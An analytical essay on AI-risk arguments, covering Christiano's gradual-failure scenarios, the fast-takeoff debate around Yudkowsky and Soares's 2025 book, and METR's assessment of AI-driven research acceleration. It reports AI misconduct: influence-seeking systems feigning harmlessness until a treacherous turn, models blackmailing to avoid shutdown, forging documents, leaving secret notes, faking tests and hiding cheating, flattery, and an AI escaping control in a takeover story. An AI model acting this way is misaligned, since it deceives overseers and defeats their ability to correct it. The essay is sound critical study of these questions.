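Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the complexity of value don't depend on how fast AI improves. But they don't explain how people would lose control of it, and if AI capabilities don't jump suddenly, defenders of the classic theory need a new argument for how that would happen.

Paul Christiano did much of the work of rebuilding the arguments. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong without one system suddenly overtaking the rest. He calls the first "going out with a whimper". Machines that learn by trial and error improve fastest at goals that people can measure quickly. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, so an AI that runs a police force with a target of fewer reports may eventually learn to suppress complaints and hide its failures. Christiano expects something similar from companies that pursue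 profit and from legislators who want to look effective. In his scenario, people at first notice these problems and choose better targets, but later the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. Because they are also getting richer, they disagree about whether anything is wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind.

In the other story, "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence. Scoring well in training is a good way to gain influence, so such a system scores well and training doesn't remove it. The system makes itself useful and looks harmless. Eventually society depends on so many machines that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

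In these stories the gap that matters is the one between machines and people, not the one between the best machine and the second best. But they need premises that Bostrom could do without:

1. People will hand most important work over to machines.
2. Competition will prevent anyone from slowing down.
3. Nobody will be able to take the work back.

Christiano defended the last premise in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. He compared the machines to 100 billion new employees. He argued that once people have delegated that much work, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from reversing the decision.

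A form of the treacherous turn also remains, since the influence-seeking systems behave well until they can gain more by misbehaving. But the turn comes when society is fragile, rather than when one machine is strong enough to win alone, so people might see failed attempts first. Christiano worries that they won't see enough of them, because if developers promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

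The claim that trial and error will fail is harder to defend. When a LessWrong user reposted Adamczewski's essay, a commenter pointed out that nobody had explained why people couldn't fix misaligned systems early, while they were still weak. The commenter then suggested that an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and that companies will keep using a faulty system if it is "aligned enough" to be useful. Another commenter imagined years of worsening accidents, with bitter arguments after each one, as some countries banned the research and others sped it up in the hope that smarter machines would help. These stories are believable, but they depend on how people respond to a problem they can see, which no one can forecast with much confidence. The first commenter still expected humanity to cope, mainly out of general faith that it would.

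The remaining conclusion is therefore weaker. Adamczewski noticed that Christiano and Grace didn't seem to have a view on whether their gradual scenarios would count as existential catastrophes. Other people had been using the weaker conclusion from the beginning. One commenter had the impression that many of those who worried about a jump thought it less than 50% likely, and perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. Someone who gives a jump a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if the jump happens, puts the risk of catastrophe from a jump at 5%, which is too low to justify telling the public that everyone will die.

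### Same conclusion, new reasons

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), written after a conference that January, lists at least six distinct arguments for worrying about AI. In the oldest, which Ngo attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a machine improves itself too quickly for anyone to correct it. Another was close to Christiano's account of gradual loss of control. Ngo thought that so many arguments for one conclusion should make people a little suspicious. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, this is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning towards what one already wants to believe.

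He also gave a reason not to make too much of this. Before nuclear weapons existed, a person could have feared that somebody would use them deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that they would upset world politics, or that the chain reaction would be far larger than planned. A movement against them in the 1930s might have included people with each of these fears. Some of the fears would look silly today, but the movement would still have been right to worry.

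Wei Dai objected that the warning was unfair to the early authors. Its first version described people who keep "your conclusions" while "your reasons" change, which sounded like an accusation against Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Dai thought many of the supposedly new arguments had been there early on, but people hadn't written them up clearly or had given them less emphasis. For example, early authors wanted a single AI in charge of the world partly because they expected a sudden intelligence explosion, but also because some, including Dai, feared that competition among many AIs would end badly whatever anyone did. Ngo apologised and reworded the sentence to apply to a field as a whole.

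Ngo then offered three possible explanations for the change, and said he would be surprised if any one of them accounted for most of it:

- *Newcomers.* People joined the field because of the old arguments, then disagreed with them and wrote new ones.
- *Changed minds.* Some of the original authors came to think differently.
- *Changed emphasis.* Readers had misunderstood the original authors, or the authors had stressed some of their beliefs too heavily.

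If newcomers replaced the arguments, nobody retreated. Christiano can't retreat from a jump that he has long argued against.

If the original authors changed their minds, a critic has to look at how they described the change. Martin quotes a good example from Yudkowsky's reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine rewriting itself was more or less what he had meant by "seed AI" in 1998. He added that "today, nineteen years later," he would talk about how abilities grow in general and treat self-rewriting as just one cause. He openly revised his account of *how* a machine would gain ability so quickly, but he still expected it to.

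There is nothing wrong with a change of emphasis, but someone retreating from a claim would also say that only their emphasis had changed, so this explanation needs support from old texts. Dai mentioned two of Yudkowsky's early proposals. One would have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more, and the other would have an AI, in effect, replace the laws of physics with safer rules. These show that Yudkowsky was already worried about human failings and dangerous technology. Dai relied on memory for the fear of competition among AIs, which is the old worry closest to Christiano's.

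They also disagreed about how much the change should lower anyone's confidence. Ngo thought that newcomers and changed minds were both weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai replied that every important field has both, so they count against AI safety only if there are more than expected. Ngo answered that he had found more than he expected, and that his opinion of the original arguments had fallen from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai accepted that anyone surprised in this way should become less confident.

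An example with invented numbers shows when a change of argument is evidence against a danger. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a danger is real. Suppose also that experts replace their main argument in 60% of the fields that study real dangers and 80% of the fields that study imaginary ones. Learning that the experts in this field have replaced theirs lowers the chance that the danger is real from 50% to 43% (0.3 divided by 0.7). If the rate were 60% in both kinds of field, the chance would stay at 50%. Dai was right that a change of argument may mean very little. But to judge how much it means, you have to compare AI safety both with other important fields and with fields where the fear is groundless, and nobody in the exchange had counted how often arguments change in the second group.

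MacAskill made the complaint more strongly on a podcast, saying that the new arguments had little in common with the old ones except their conclusion. Martin answered that the two camps still agree that progress explodes once AI matches humans, and disagree only about what happens before then. He found an interview in which Christiano said nearly the same thing. On this account, people became less confident in a jump but kept most of the theory. This fairly describes the argument about growth, but it doesn't fit the example of the police force that learns to hide complaints, which could go wrong without any explosion in progress.

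Ngo later added a note to his post saying that his views had shifted significantly. He had come to see four of his arguments, including the oldest one and the one like Christiano's, as parts of a single argument: AI would make humans the second most intelligent species and so give machines control of humanity's future. If he is right, the field's reasons for worrying about AI changed less than he had thought when he wrote the post.

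### One shot

Collier renewed the complaint in 2025. She objected that AI technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's core story had not, and that the story still needed a jump which Yudkowsky and Soares no longer defended. She wrote that their book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction, yet they also claim in it that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". She argued that people would get more than one shot if progress was continuous, even if it was quite fast. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review that his arguments didn't depend on fast takeoff, and she published his response and her disagreement with it.

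Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, took Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He agreed that MIRI had talked about runaway self-improvement since its earliest days, but denied that the case for danger rests on it. He pointed out that in the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until after humans have lost control, and that this was a deliberate choice. He compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it.

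Two claims are easy to confuse. The cautious one is that developers must succeed on the first *critical* try, meaning the first time they build an AI that could take over if they got its goals wrong. The bold one is that nothing they learn from weaker systems will help them on that try. A comment under Harms's post includes Christiano's remark, previously quoted by MacAskill, that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between the two. Christiano accepts the cautious claim and rejects the bold one. The same comment quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who complained that the people he was arguing with kept switching between "X is true" and "X would be true even if progress were gradual".

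These are motte-and-bailey charges, though they don't use the term. Harms defends the cautious claim well. He says that work on today's systems is relevant but insufficient, and that studying them is clearly worthwhile. It is less certain that Yudkowsky would say the same. Collier reads the book as saying that such work is useless, while Harms offers what he imagines Yudkowsky would reply. Proving equivocation would require quotations in which Yudkowsky makes both claims, and the comment doesn't supply them.

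The cautious claim is also much less frightening by itself. If a lorry's load grows by a kilogram a day, one day it will be heavy enough to break a bridge, but an engineer who has watched the cracks spread will have plenty of warning. Harms suggests that AI might be different because a system too weak to take over has no reason to try, so the first one with a reason may also be the first to show the fault. He calls this a hard question and says his case doesn't depend on the answer.

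Barnett rejected even the cautious claim. In a comment on the post, he compared AI to a future in which parents use genetic engineering to have ever more capable children. Each generation would be a little more able and hold a little more of the world's wealth and power than the last, but nobody would ever build "the superhuman". He expects control to pass to AI in the same gradual way. If he is right, no single release will be a critical try on which everything depends. One reply was that the point of no return might come long before anybody noticed a takeover, because people would already depend too heavily on AI to stop.

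In a draft that Harms quoted, Collier had called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the comments, she agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording available and that it wasn't accurate. She still maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. In the book's story, engineers let an AI think overnight with a new technique, and it works out how to escape. Another participant answered that earlier versions of the AI had already had similar thoughts, and that real AI models also gain several new techniques at once. Collier replied that if the new abilities are only stronger versions of old ones, the lessons from the old ones ought to help.

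This was an open revision, and it brought the two sides closer. Collier said that MIRI's case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but that she couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms liked that line and agreed that the book doesn't prove certainty. So a discontinuity isn't needed to show that superintelligence would be dangerous. It supported the further step from "dangerous" to "almost certainly fatal", and someone who gives it up needs another reason for that step.

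### An older layer and a newer one

A commenter on Collier's review argued that MIRI does have another reason, and that she missed it because she conflated two layers of argument. The older layer dates from when MIRI expected people to design AI deliberately. Its main problem was *reflective stability*, whether a machine keeps its original goals as it learns to think in new ways. According to the commenter, this problem never depended on a sudden explosion, because people also change how they think, at an ordinary pace. Enough understanding and careful design could have solved it.

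The newer difficulty came with deep learning. Developers now train a system until it performs well, but its goals may differ from the one they trained it on. The commenter thought this was nearly unavoidable and that the older difficulty remained. On this account, MIRI's conclusion did change, because Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. The commenter couldn't find the message in which Yudkowsky had said this, but the claim matches the reply under Barnett's 2023 post that called the success of deep learning a reason for pessimism.

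Harms reports a similar change. Yudkowsky had told him a few days earlier that the book plays down the old argument about the fragility of value because today's methods are too crude to get a machine's values almost right. The worry now is a machine whose goals look roughly right in training but turn out to be very different outside it.

This is a real answer to the complaint that nothing in MIRI's story has changed, but a weaker one to the suspicion of motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky lost one reason for alarm, or at least stopped needing it, and found a stronger one. That can happen to an honest person. But gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn, and nobody in these exchanges showed how much this had lowered MIRI's estimate of the risk before deep learning raised it again.

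MIRI still defends its prediction of a jump, if less often, while arguing that the danger would remain without one, so it would be wrong to call any of this a retreat. Yudkowsky denied that his arguments need a jump, but he didn't deny having predicted one. Harms reports that he still considers an explosion at least somewhat likely. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its own case, says that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result" in superintelligence.

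### AI that speeds up AI research

In late 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at whether the feedback loop had begun. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

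The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation gives a pace of 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers can't check the reasoning.

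The classic theory deserves some credit for this. Good predicted the loop in 1965, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it would be "really odd" if progress kept to its old curve once computers were doing the research. But the theory's bold claim was that the loop would either fizzle out or explode, with very little in between, and a pace that doubles over about a year is in between. By AI Impacts' measure, it isn't a jump. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, so it gained one extra year over twelve months, while the chess programs of 2007 gained five years in a single step. Martin's gradual scenario from 2020 fits better, since he expected AI to speed up research a little before it sped it up a lot.

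There is also little sign of one company leaving the others behind. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times the old pace. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Either could explain the difference without Anthropic pulling away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the finding is consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) At twice the old pace, a company with a three-month lead is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace, which is useful in business but hardly enough to take over the world.

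So the evidence to date favours the cautious claim that AI will improve quickly at several companies at once, but it doesn't show that a jump won't come later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anyone who thinks there is a threshold can still say that AI hasn't reached it, though this reply becomes less informative each time they have to repeat it.

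The cautious claim isn't very reassuring either, because people can learn from weaker systems only if they have time to study them. If developers used to have a year between generations of models, a doubled pace leaves them six months to find out what is wrong with the current one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

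Mowshowitz draws a bolder conclusion from the assessment. He wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he thought it would probably go very badly if it came that soon. He also said that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the effects could be smaller than people expect. If no such self-improvement has happened by the end of 2027, he can point to those caveats without retreating from what he wrote.

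## From "everyone dies" to "a serious risk": the debate over the 2025 book

Critics usually have to search old posts and talks for a bold claim from the classic theory, but in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put one on the cover of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, quotes them as adding, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Nobody disputes that they made the claim, but people disagree about how much it covers and whether the book's defenders retreat to a weaker claim when critics press them.

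### The sentence behind the title

The book's title shortens a longer sentence, which the LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* quotes. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. The post's author takes "superintelligence" to mean an AI smart enough to defeat humanity, and "current techniques" to mean any in which developers grow a system through training and can't predict how powerful the next one will be or how it will handle unusual cases.

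The claim is conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine. Harms, the MIRI researcher, says the book also claims that humanity could plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop building it until they have better ones. The authors call the title claim "an easy call", but they don't say that about when superintelligence will arrive. Reason's reviewer says they believe AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines. That can't be right, because they wrote the book to persuade governments to prevent it.

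Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects instead that the book's title is dishonest, because most readers will take it literally, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean only that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence in the near future. A title can mislead people who never open the book, but Yudkowsky and Soares published the qualifications along with the title, so anyone who cites those qualifications now is correcting a misreading rather than retreating.

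### What counts as a current technique

A commenter under *The title is reasonable* thought its author was using those qualifications as a motte. In the commenter's version, the motte is that everyone would die if people built superintelligence directly, by scaling up something like today's methods without understanding them better. The bailey is that everyone will die "on the current trajectory" unless there is a miracle or a long pause, perhaps of more than 15 years.

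The commenter expects methods to change before anyone builds superintelligence. Companies would first have a huge workforce of AIs short of superintelligence, which would develop new ways to build and align their successors. The broad claim would still apply to a superintelligence built in these new ways, but the narrow one wouldn't. The commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares clearly meant the broad claim.

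The post's author had written that anyone who expects a dramatic improvement in our understanding of AI doesn't really disagree with the book. Under criticism, the author admitted that this phrasing was "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish" and explained that the book sets a very high bar, which more progress at the current rate wouldn't meet. So a defender had offered a narrower claim than the book's and then publicly corrected it, while Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't narrowed their own claim.

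Sympathetic readers also understand the claim broadly. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (March 2026), which introduces a video based on the book, summarises the argument as "the current trajectory to superintelligent AI will kill everyone". The presenter had interviewed Soares for five hours for the video.

But the broad claim needs more support than the narrow one. The commenter asked whether the book's thesis would still hold after a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years on alignment. Another participant doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without slowing down first. The commenter then made a rough calculation that assumed less labour. It gave about a 70% chance that companies would fail to reach the point where they could safely hand alignment research to AIs if they divided their safety effort as the commenter expected,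 and about 25% if they divided it ideally. The commenter later called one of the inputs behind the 70% too pessimistic. Even so, someone can accuse the book's defenders of a motte-and-bailey and still believe that things may well go badly. The commenter objects to how confidently the book rules out a rescue by AI labour.

The narrow claim isn't trivial either. Another participant pointed out that most people don't know that today's methods might be lethal at larger scale, and would happily approve the training runs. Many people dispute the narrow claim, so it doesn't fit Shackel's description of a motte as a claim that nobody disputes.

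### How sure the authors are

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the title on the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*. They say they didn't mean to express "complete certitude", and compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might still save the friend. But they still claim near-certainty, calling it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone and writing that readers' loved ones will die "with very high probability" unless governments step in.

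Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes two camps of people worried about AI, one moderate and one blunt, and judges that both honestly believe what they say. Each camp also thinks its own message is better public relations.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and found its authors far too confident. He listed five ways that humanity might escape, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

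1. People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
3. Better alignment methods make them safe (70%).
4. A dangerous AI fails in an early attempt at something terrible, and people shut it down (60%).
5. A superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

A catastrophe happens only if all five fail, so he multiplied 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 and got about 2.6%. He told his readers that they were still much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and encouraged many of them to look for jobs in AI alignment.

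Harms replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. The stages may also be more closely linked than the estimate reflects. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, so better methods are likelier to fail too. If the chance of failure at stages 3 and 4 is 60% each, instead of 30% and 40%, the total rises to about 8%, which is three times the original estimate but still far from "everyone dies". Even if stages 3, 4 and 5 were certain to fail, the total would be only 27% (0.9 × 0.3). Reaching the book's conclusion therefore requires rejecting the 70% figure for ordinary training, so the argument is mainly about what ordinary training produces.

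Harms also replied that the book's thesis is a claim about the world, that everyone will die, and not a claim that readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. He thought a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would be making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident. Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and didn't find any.

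He is right that an author can be overconfident about a real danger. But Bentham's Bulldog was also making a claim about the world. If the chance of catastrophe is 2.6%, the thesis is almost certainly false, and giving the probability is a precise way of saying so. Stating flatly that everyone will die also gives readers the impression that the author is sure.

One commenter asked Harms why the authors had chosen that title if they weren't trying to convince people of it. Harms answered that he thought the purpose was to get people to take the risk seriously, and not really to make them think the thesis was clearly true. His answer is the closest anyone in these exchanges comes to a retreat, and it fits badly with "an easy call" and "overwhelmingly more likely". But Harms was guessing at the purpose of other people's book, and he didn't weaken his own claim. In the same essay he described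 himself as very pessimistic.

### Death and other disasters

People can also weaken the claim by changing the outcome it predicts for humanity. *The title is reasonable* gives a 60% chance that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence, but an 80% chance of an "unrecoverably catastrophic" outcome. The 2.6% from Bentham's Bulldog likewise includes worlds in which humans survive but lose control. *Varieties of doom* complains that "doom" has become a "seven way motte-and-bailey" between outcomes, some better than death and some worse, which makes people seem to agree more than they do.

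The complaint applies less to the book than to anyone who reports a "probability of doom" without saying what it covers. According to *The title is reasonable*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI might keep humans as pets. They think it unlikely, but they point out that people keep dogs, not wolves, and ask readers to imagine AI changing humans as much as people changed wolves. They openly move from the claim "you will die" to "you wouldn't like the alternative".

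### MacAskill and the 10% argument

MacAskill called the book disappointing in a short review on Twitter. He thought its proposed ban was extremely unlikely and might do harm. He thought people should plan to have each generation of AIs help align a slightly stronger one.

Bensinger, who works at MIRI, answered by listing what he thought MacAskill had to believe. Alignment would have to be easy enough for researchers to solve with the help of weak AIs, and they would need enough time to do it. Even the least careful companies would have to behave responsibly, and whoever ended up with superintelligence would have to use it wisely. Bensinger found it hard to see how anyone could be more than 90% confident that all of this was true. That leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, and nobody would put their family on a plane with that chance of crashing if they could avoid it.

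MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread him. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and he wants "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI down at the crucial stage. But he also said that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something much stronger than a 10% risk, and that he had aimed his review at that claim. To avoid his own bias, he had asked GPT-5 Pro to summarise the book. According to its summary, Yudkowsky and Soares think building superhuman AI would be "predictably fatal" and therefore want an immediate global halt. MacAskill agreed that someone could think the risk was 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he didn't know anybody who held that view.

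Bensinger held to his position, writing in the same reply that humans and weak AIs would make "basically none" of the necessary progress on alignment if companies kept racing. He compared gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He used the 10% to argue that MacAskill's plan was reckless even on generous assumptions, and never presented it as what the book had meant. But MacAskill is right that this doesn't defend the book, because a reader persuaded that racing ahead has a 10% chance of ruin should conclude that the title is probably wrong.

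Buck Shlegeris took MacAskill's side in a discussion with Bensinger. He agreed that weaker claims, such as that the companies are reckless and that governments should get involved, matter more for deciding what to do, but said that the authors had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, so a reviewer could reasonably answer that one. Bensinger accepted this. He said that agreement on the weaker claims mattered far more to him than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher, and he apologised for misreading MacAskill.

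The AI researcher Neel Nanda made a similar point in the comments on *The title is reasonable*. Before finishing the book, he had the impression that it defended a probability of death above 98%. He thought a figure above 20% would be "highly defensible" and enough to support many of the book's conclusions, and that claiming more than necessary made the book easy to attack.

### When it is fair to fall back on a lower number

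A speaker can argue from an opponent's number without being evasive. Someone who says "I think the risk is 95%, and you think it's 10%, but even at 10% we should do this" still claims 95% but doesn't ask the listener to accept it. The argument becomes a substitution if the speaker later treats agreement on 10% as agreement with the book, or uses that agreement to justify a measure that only the higher number supports.

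Suppose a global ban would halve the risk from AI but add eight percentage points of risk from other disasters, such as a war over illegal data centres. If the risk from AI is 90%, the ban cuts the total risk to 53%, but if the risk from AI is 10%, the ban raises the total to 13%. On these invented figures, the ban makes people safer only if the risk from AI is above 16%, so showing that the risk is 10% would not be enough to justify the ban.

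MacAskill thinks such downsides are real. He worries that a badly designed ban could concentrate power dangerously, and that the book's message could put people off cheaper measures. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled the world's charitable spending on AI safety. The person took AI takeover very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered this a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill guesses that an earlier *Time* article by Yudkowsky was partly responsible.

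*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* handles one case of this kind well. It quotes an endorsement by Jack Shanahan, the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, who is sceptical that the current trajectory will lead to extinction but thinks the authors' proposals deserve serious consideration. The quotation includes his doubts as well as his praise, so readers won't assume he agrees with the book's title.

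### Six cases of bad behaviour

If the outcome depends on what ordinary training produces, existing models should provide some evidence. Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize found almost none in the book's chapter on the subject. The best they could find was a list in the online appendix, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. There Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs have strange drives which only mostly coincide with being helpful, and they give six examples:

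1. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 schemed in tests. It lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
2. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic designed, nine out of ten models were willing, or at least acted as if they were willing, to let a human die so that they could avoid an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on difficult programming tasks by faking the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
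4. xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots have driven some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The authors write that these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts", and not at all like what you'd expect if it were easy to make AIs nice.

Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't antisemitic. Yudkowsky and Soares also favour making humans more intelligent. Barnett and colleagues argue that if Yudkowsky and Soares would accept superintelligent humans, they should accept superintelligent AIs with similar morals.

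A LessWrong user called S.K. replied to the essay point by point. S.K. wrote that almost no ordinary person would start playing MechaHitler because an employer had told them not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Roughly that instruction allegedly led Grok to do so, and an employee wrote it, not somebody trying to break the system. S.K. also mentioned that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit.

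S.K. is right that the trigger can be alien even when the behaviour is human. The authors' best evidence for strangeness comes after their list of six, further down the same page, where they describe chatbots whose conversations with one another turn into gibberish and a version of Claude that repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss either example.

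The six cases are evidence against the theory that AI is easy to make nice, but they are only weak evidence on whether its drives are alien or human. Suppose the chance of seeing behaviour like this is 90% under the alien theory, 80% under the human theory, and 20% under the "easy" theory. Someone who initially thought the three equally likely should then give them probabilities of about 47%, 42% and 11%. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the alien theory, which is their own, only with the "easy" theory, its weakest rival.

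Later evidence about the first case helps Barnett's side. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulations in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Models from other companies did it too, and they acknowledged the ethical problem before going ahead. But according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic now thinks Claude learned this mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the model was copying a character that humans invented, and the case is poor evidence that intelligent systems conclude on their own that they should survive. It still shows a company getting behaviour it hadn't asked for.

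Human-like drives could also be dangerous. S.K. argued that if AIs have them, aligning AI could be as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. An EA Forum commenter on the essay considered this a different argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI's goals will almost certainly be *alien*, so anyone who switches to arguing that human goals can be dangerous too should acknowledge the change. S.K. did so by asking readers to "suppose" that the drives were human. A defender who switched without saying so would be retreating to a motte.

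### Could anything count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers train them to imitate humans and seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. Many goals could lead a person to share food, including that one, but without specific evidence the suspicion is implausible.

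The comparison is unfair in one way, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly, whereas nobody trained the co-worker to bring cookies. A chatbot's friendliness is therefore weaker evidence, and misbehaviour that survives the training is stronger evidence. But some of the misbehaviour comes from tests that encourage it, which makes it weaker evidence too. The appendix itself quotes Anthropic's statement that the prompts given to the early Claude Opus 4 "invite" the relevant kind of reasoning.

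S.K. answered, much as Harms had answered Collier, that models too weak to take over have no reason to try. If so, the absence of plots can't count against the theory until AIs are much stronger.

Yudkowsky and Soares do propose a test, which is to watch how an AI behaves in strange and high-pressure situations to learn what it will pursue once it has matured. By that standard, models that behaved well under such pressure would be evidence against their argument. But they weaken the test by adding that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because AIs might rewrite themselves or a new kind of AI might replace today's. Harms goes further, saying that even if "everything seemed fine", he wouldn't believe existing models were aligned, because human values are complex and fragile. He thinks these models do in fact misbehave when tested. Elsewhere he accepts that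 it would be fair to criticise anyone who had predicted that all models the size of Claude would be obviously sociopathic.

So good behaviour today would change Yudkowsky and Soares's views a little and Harms's hardly at all. That isn't dishonest, and it isn't a motte-and-bailey unless they once predicted bad behaviour at this stage. But they can't also claim much support from the bad behaviour, because neither result strongly confirms a theory that would have survived either one.

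In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger makes a prediction that people could check sooner. Partly paraphrasing a colleague, he expects that if companies ask slightly superhuman AIs to solve alignment, the AIs will admit they are stumped, make no visible progress, confidently lead people in the wrong direction, or secretly work against them. He would be wrong if such AIs produced alignment methods that researchers could understand and verify. However, the last two kinds of failure might look like success at first.

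Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on MIRI's old comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having children but didn't stop them from inventing contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objected that many people grow up in societies that condemn extramarital sex and have it anyway. That shows people don't always live up to the values they were taught, but it doesn't show that they learned alien ones.

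Harms conceded that the main text of the book doesn't fully explore how evolution differs from training. Bensinger said the argument doesn't need evolution at all, because training for success tends to produce a mess of conflicting drives that happen to balance in the training environment. This is a claim about how networks learn, so researchers can investigate it in today's models, which makes it a better answer to the charge of unfalsifiability than the evolution analogy was.

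### People who never said "everyone dies"

Many people who think AI could be catastrophic never held the book's thesis. Mowshowitz wrote in his *Book Review* that he is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks they are probably right, which he considers enough to make building superintelligence under current conditions very unwise. Lawfare's review calls the thesis unproven because it depends on the open questions of how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, but a person can be unsure about all three and still be alarmed.

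In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he put the risk of human extinction at more than 10% within a decade, but judged that current models pose little risk. His estimate is weaker than "everyone dies", but it isn't a retreat from that claim. Nothing in it suggests that Hubinger ever made the claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who did, haven't withdrawn it.

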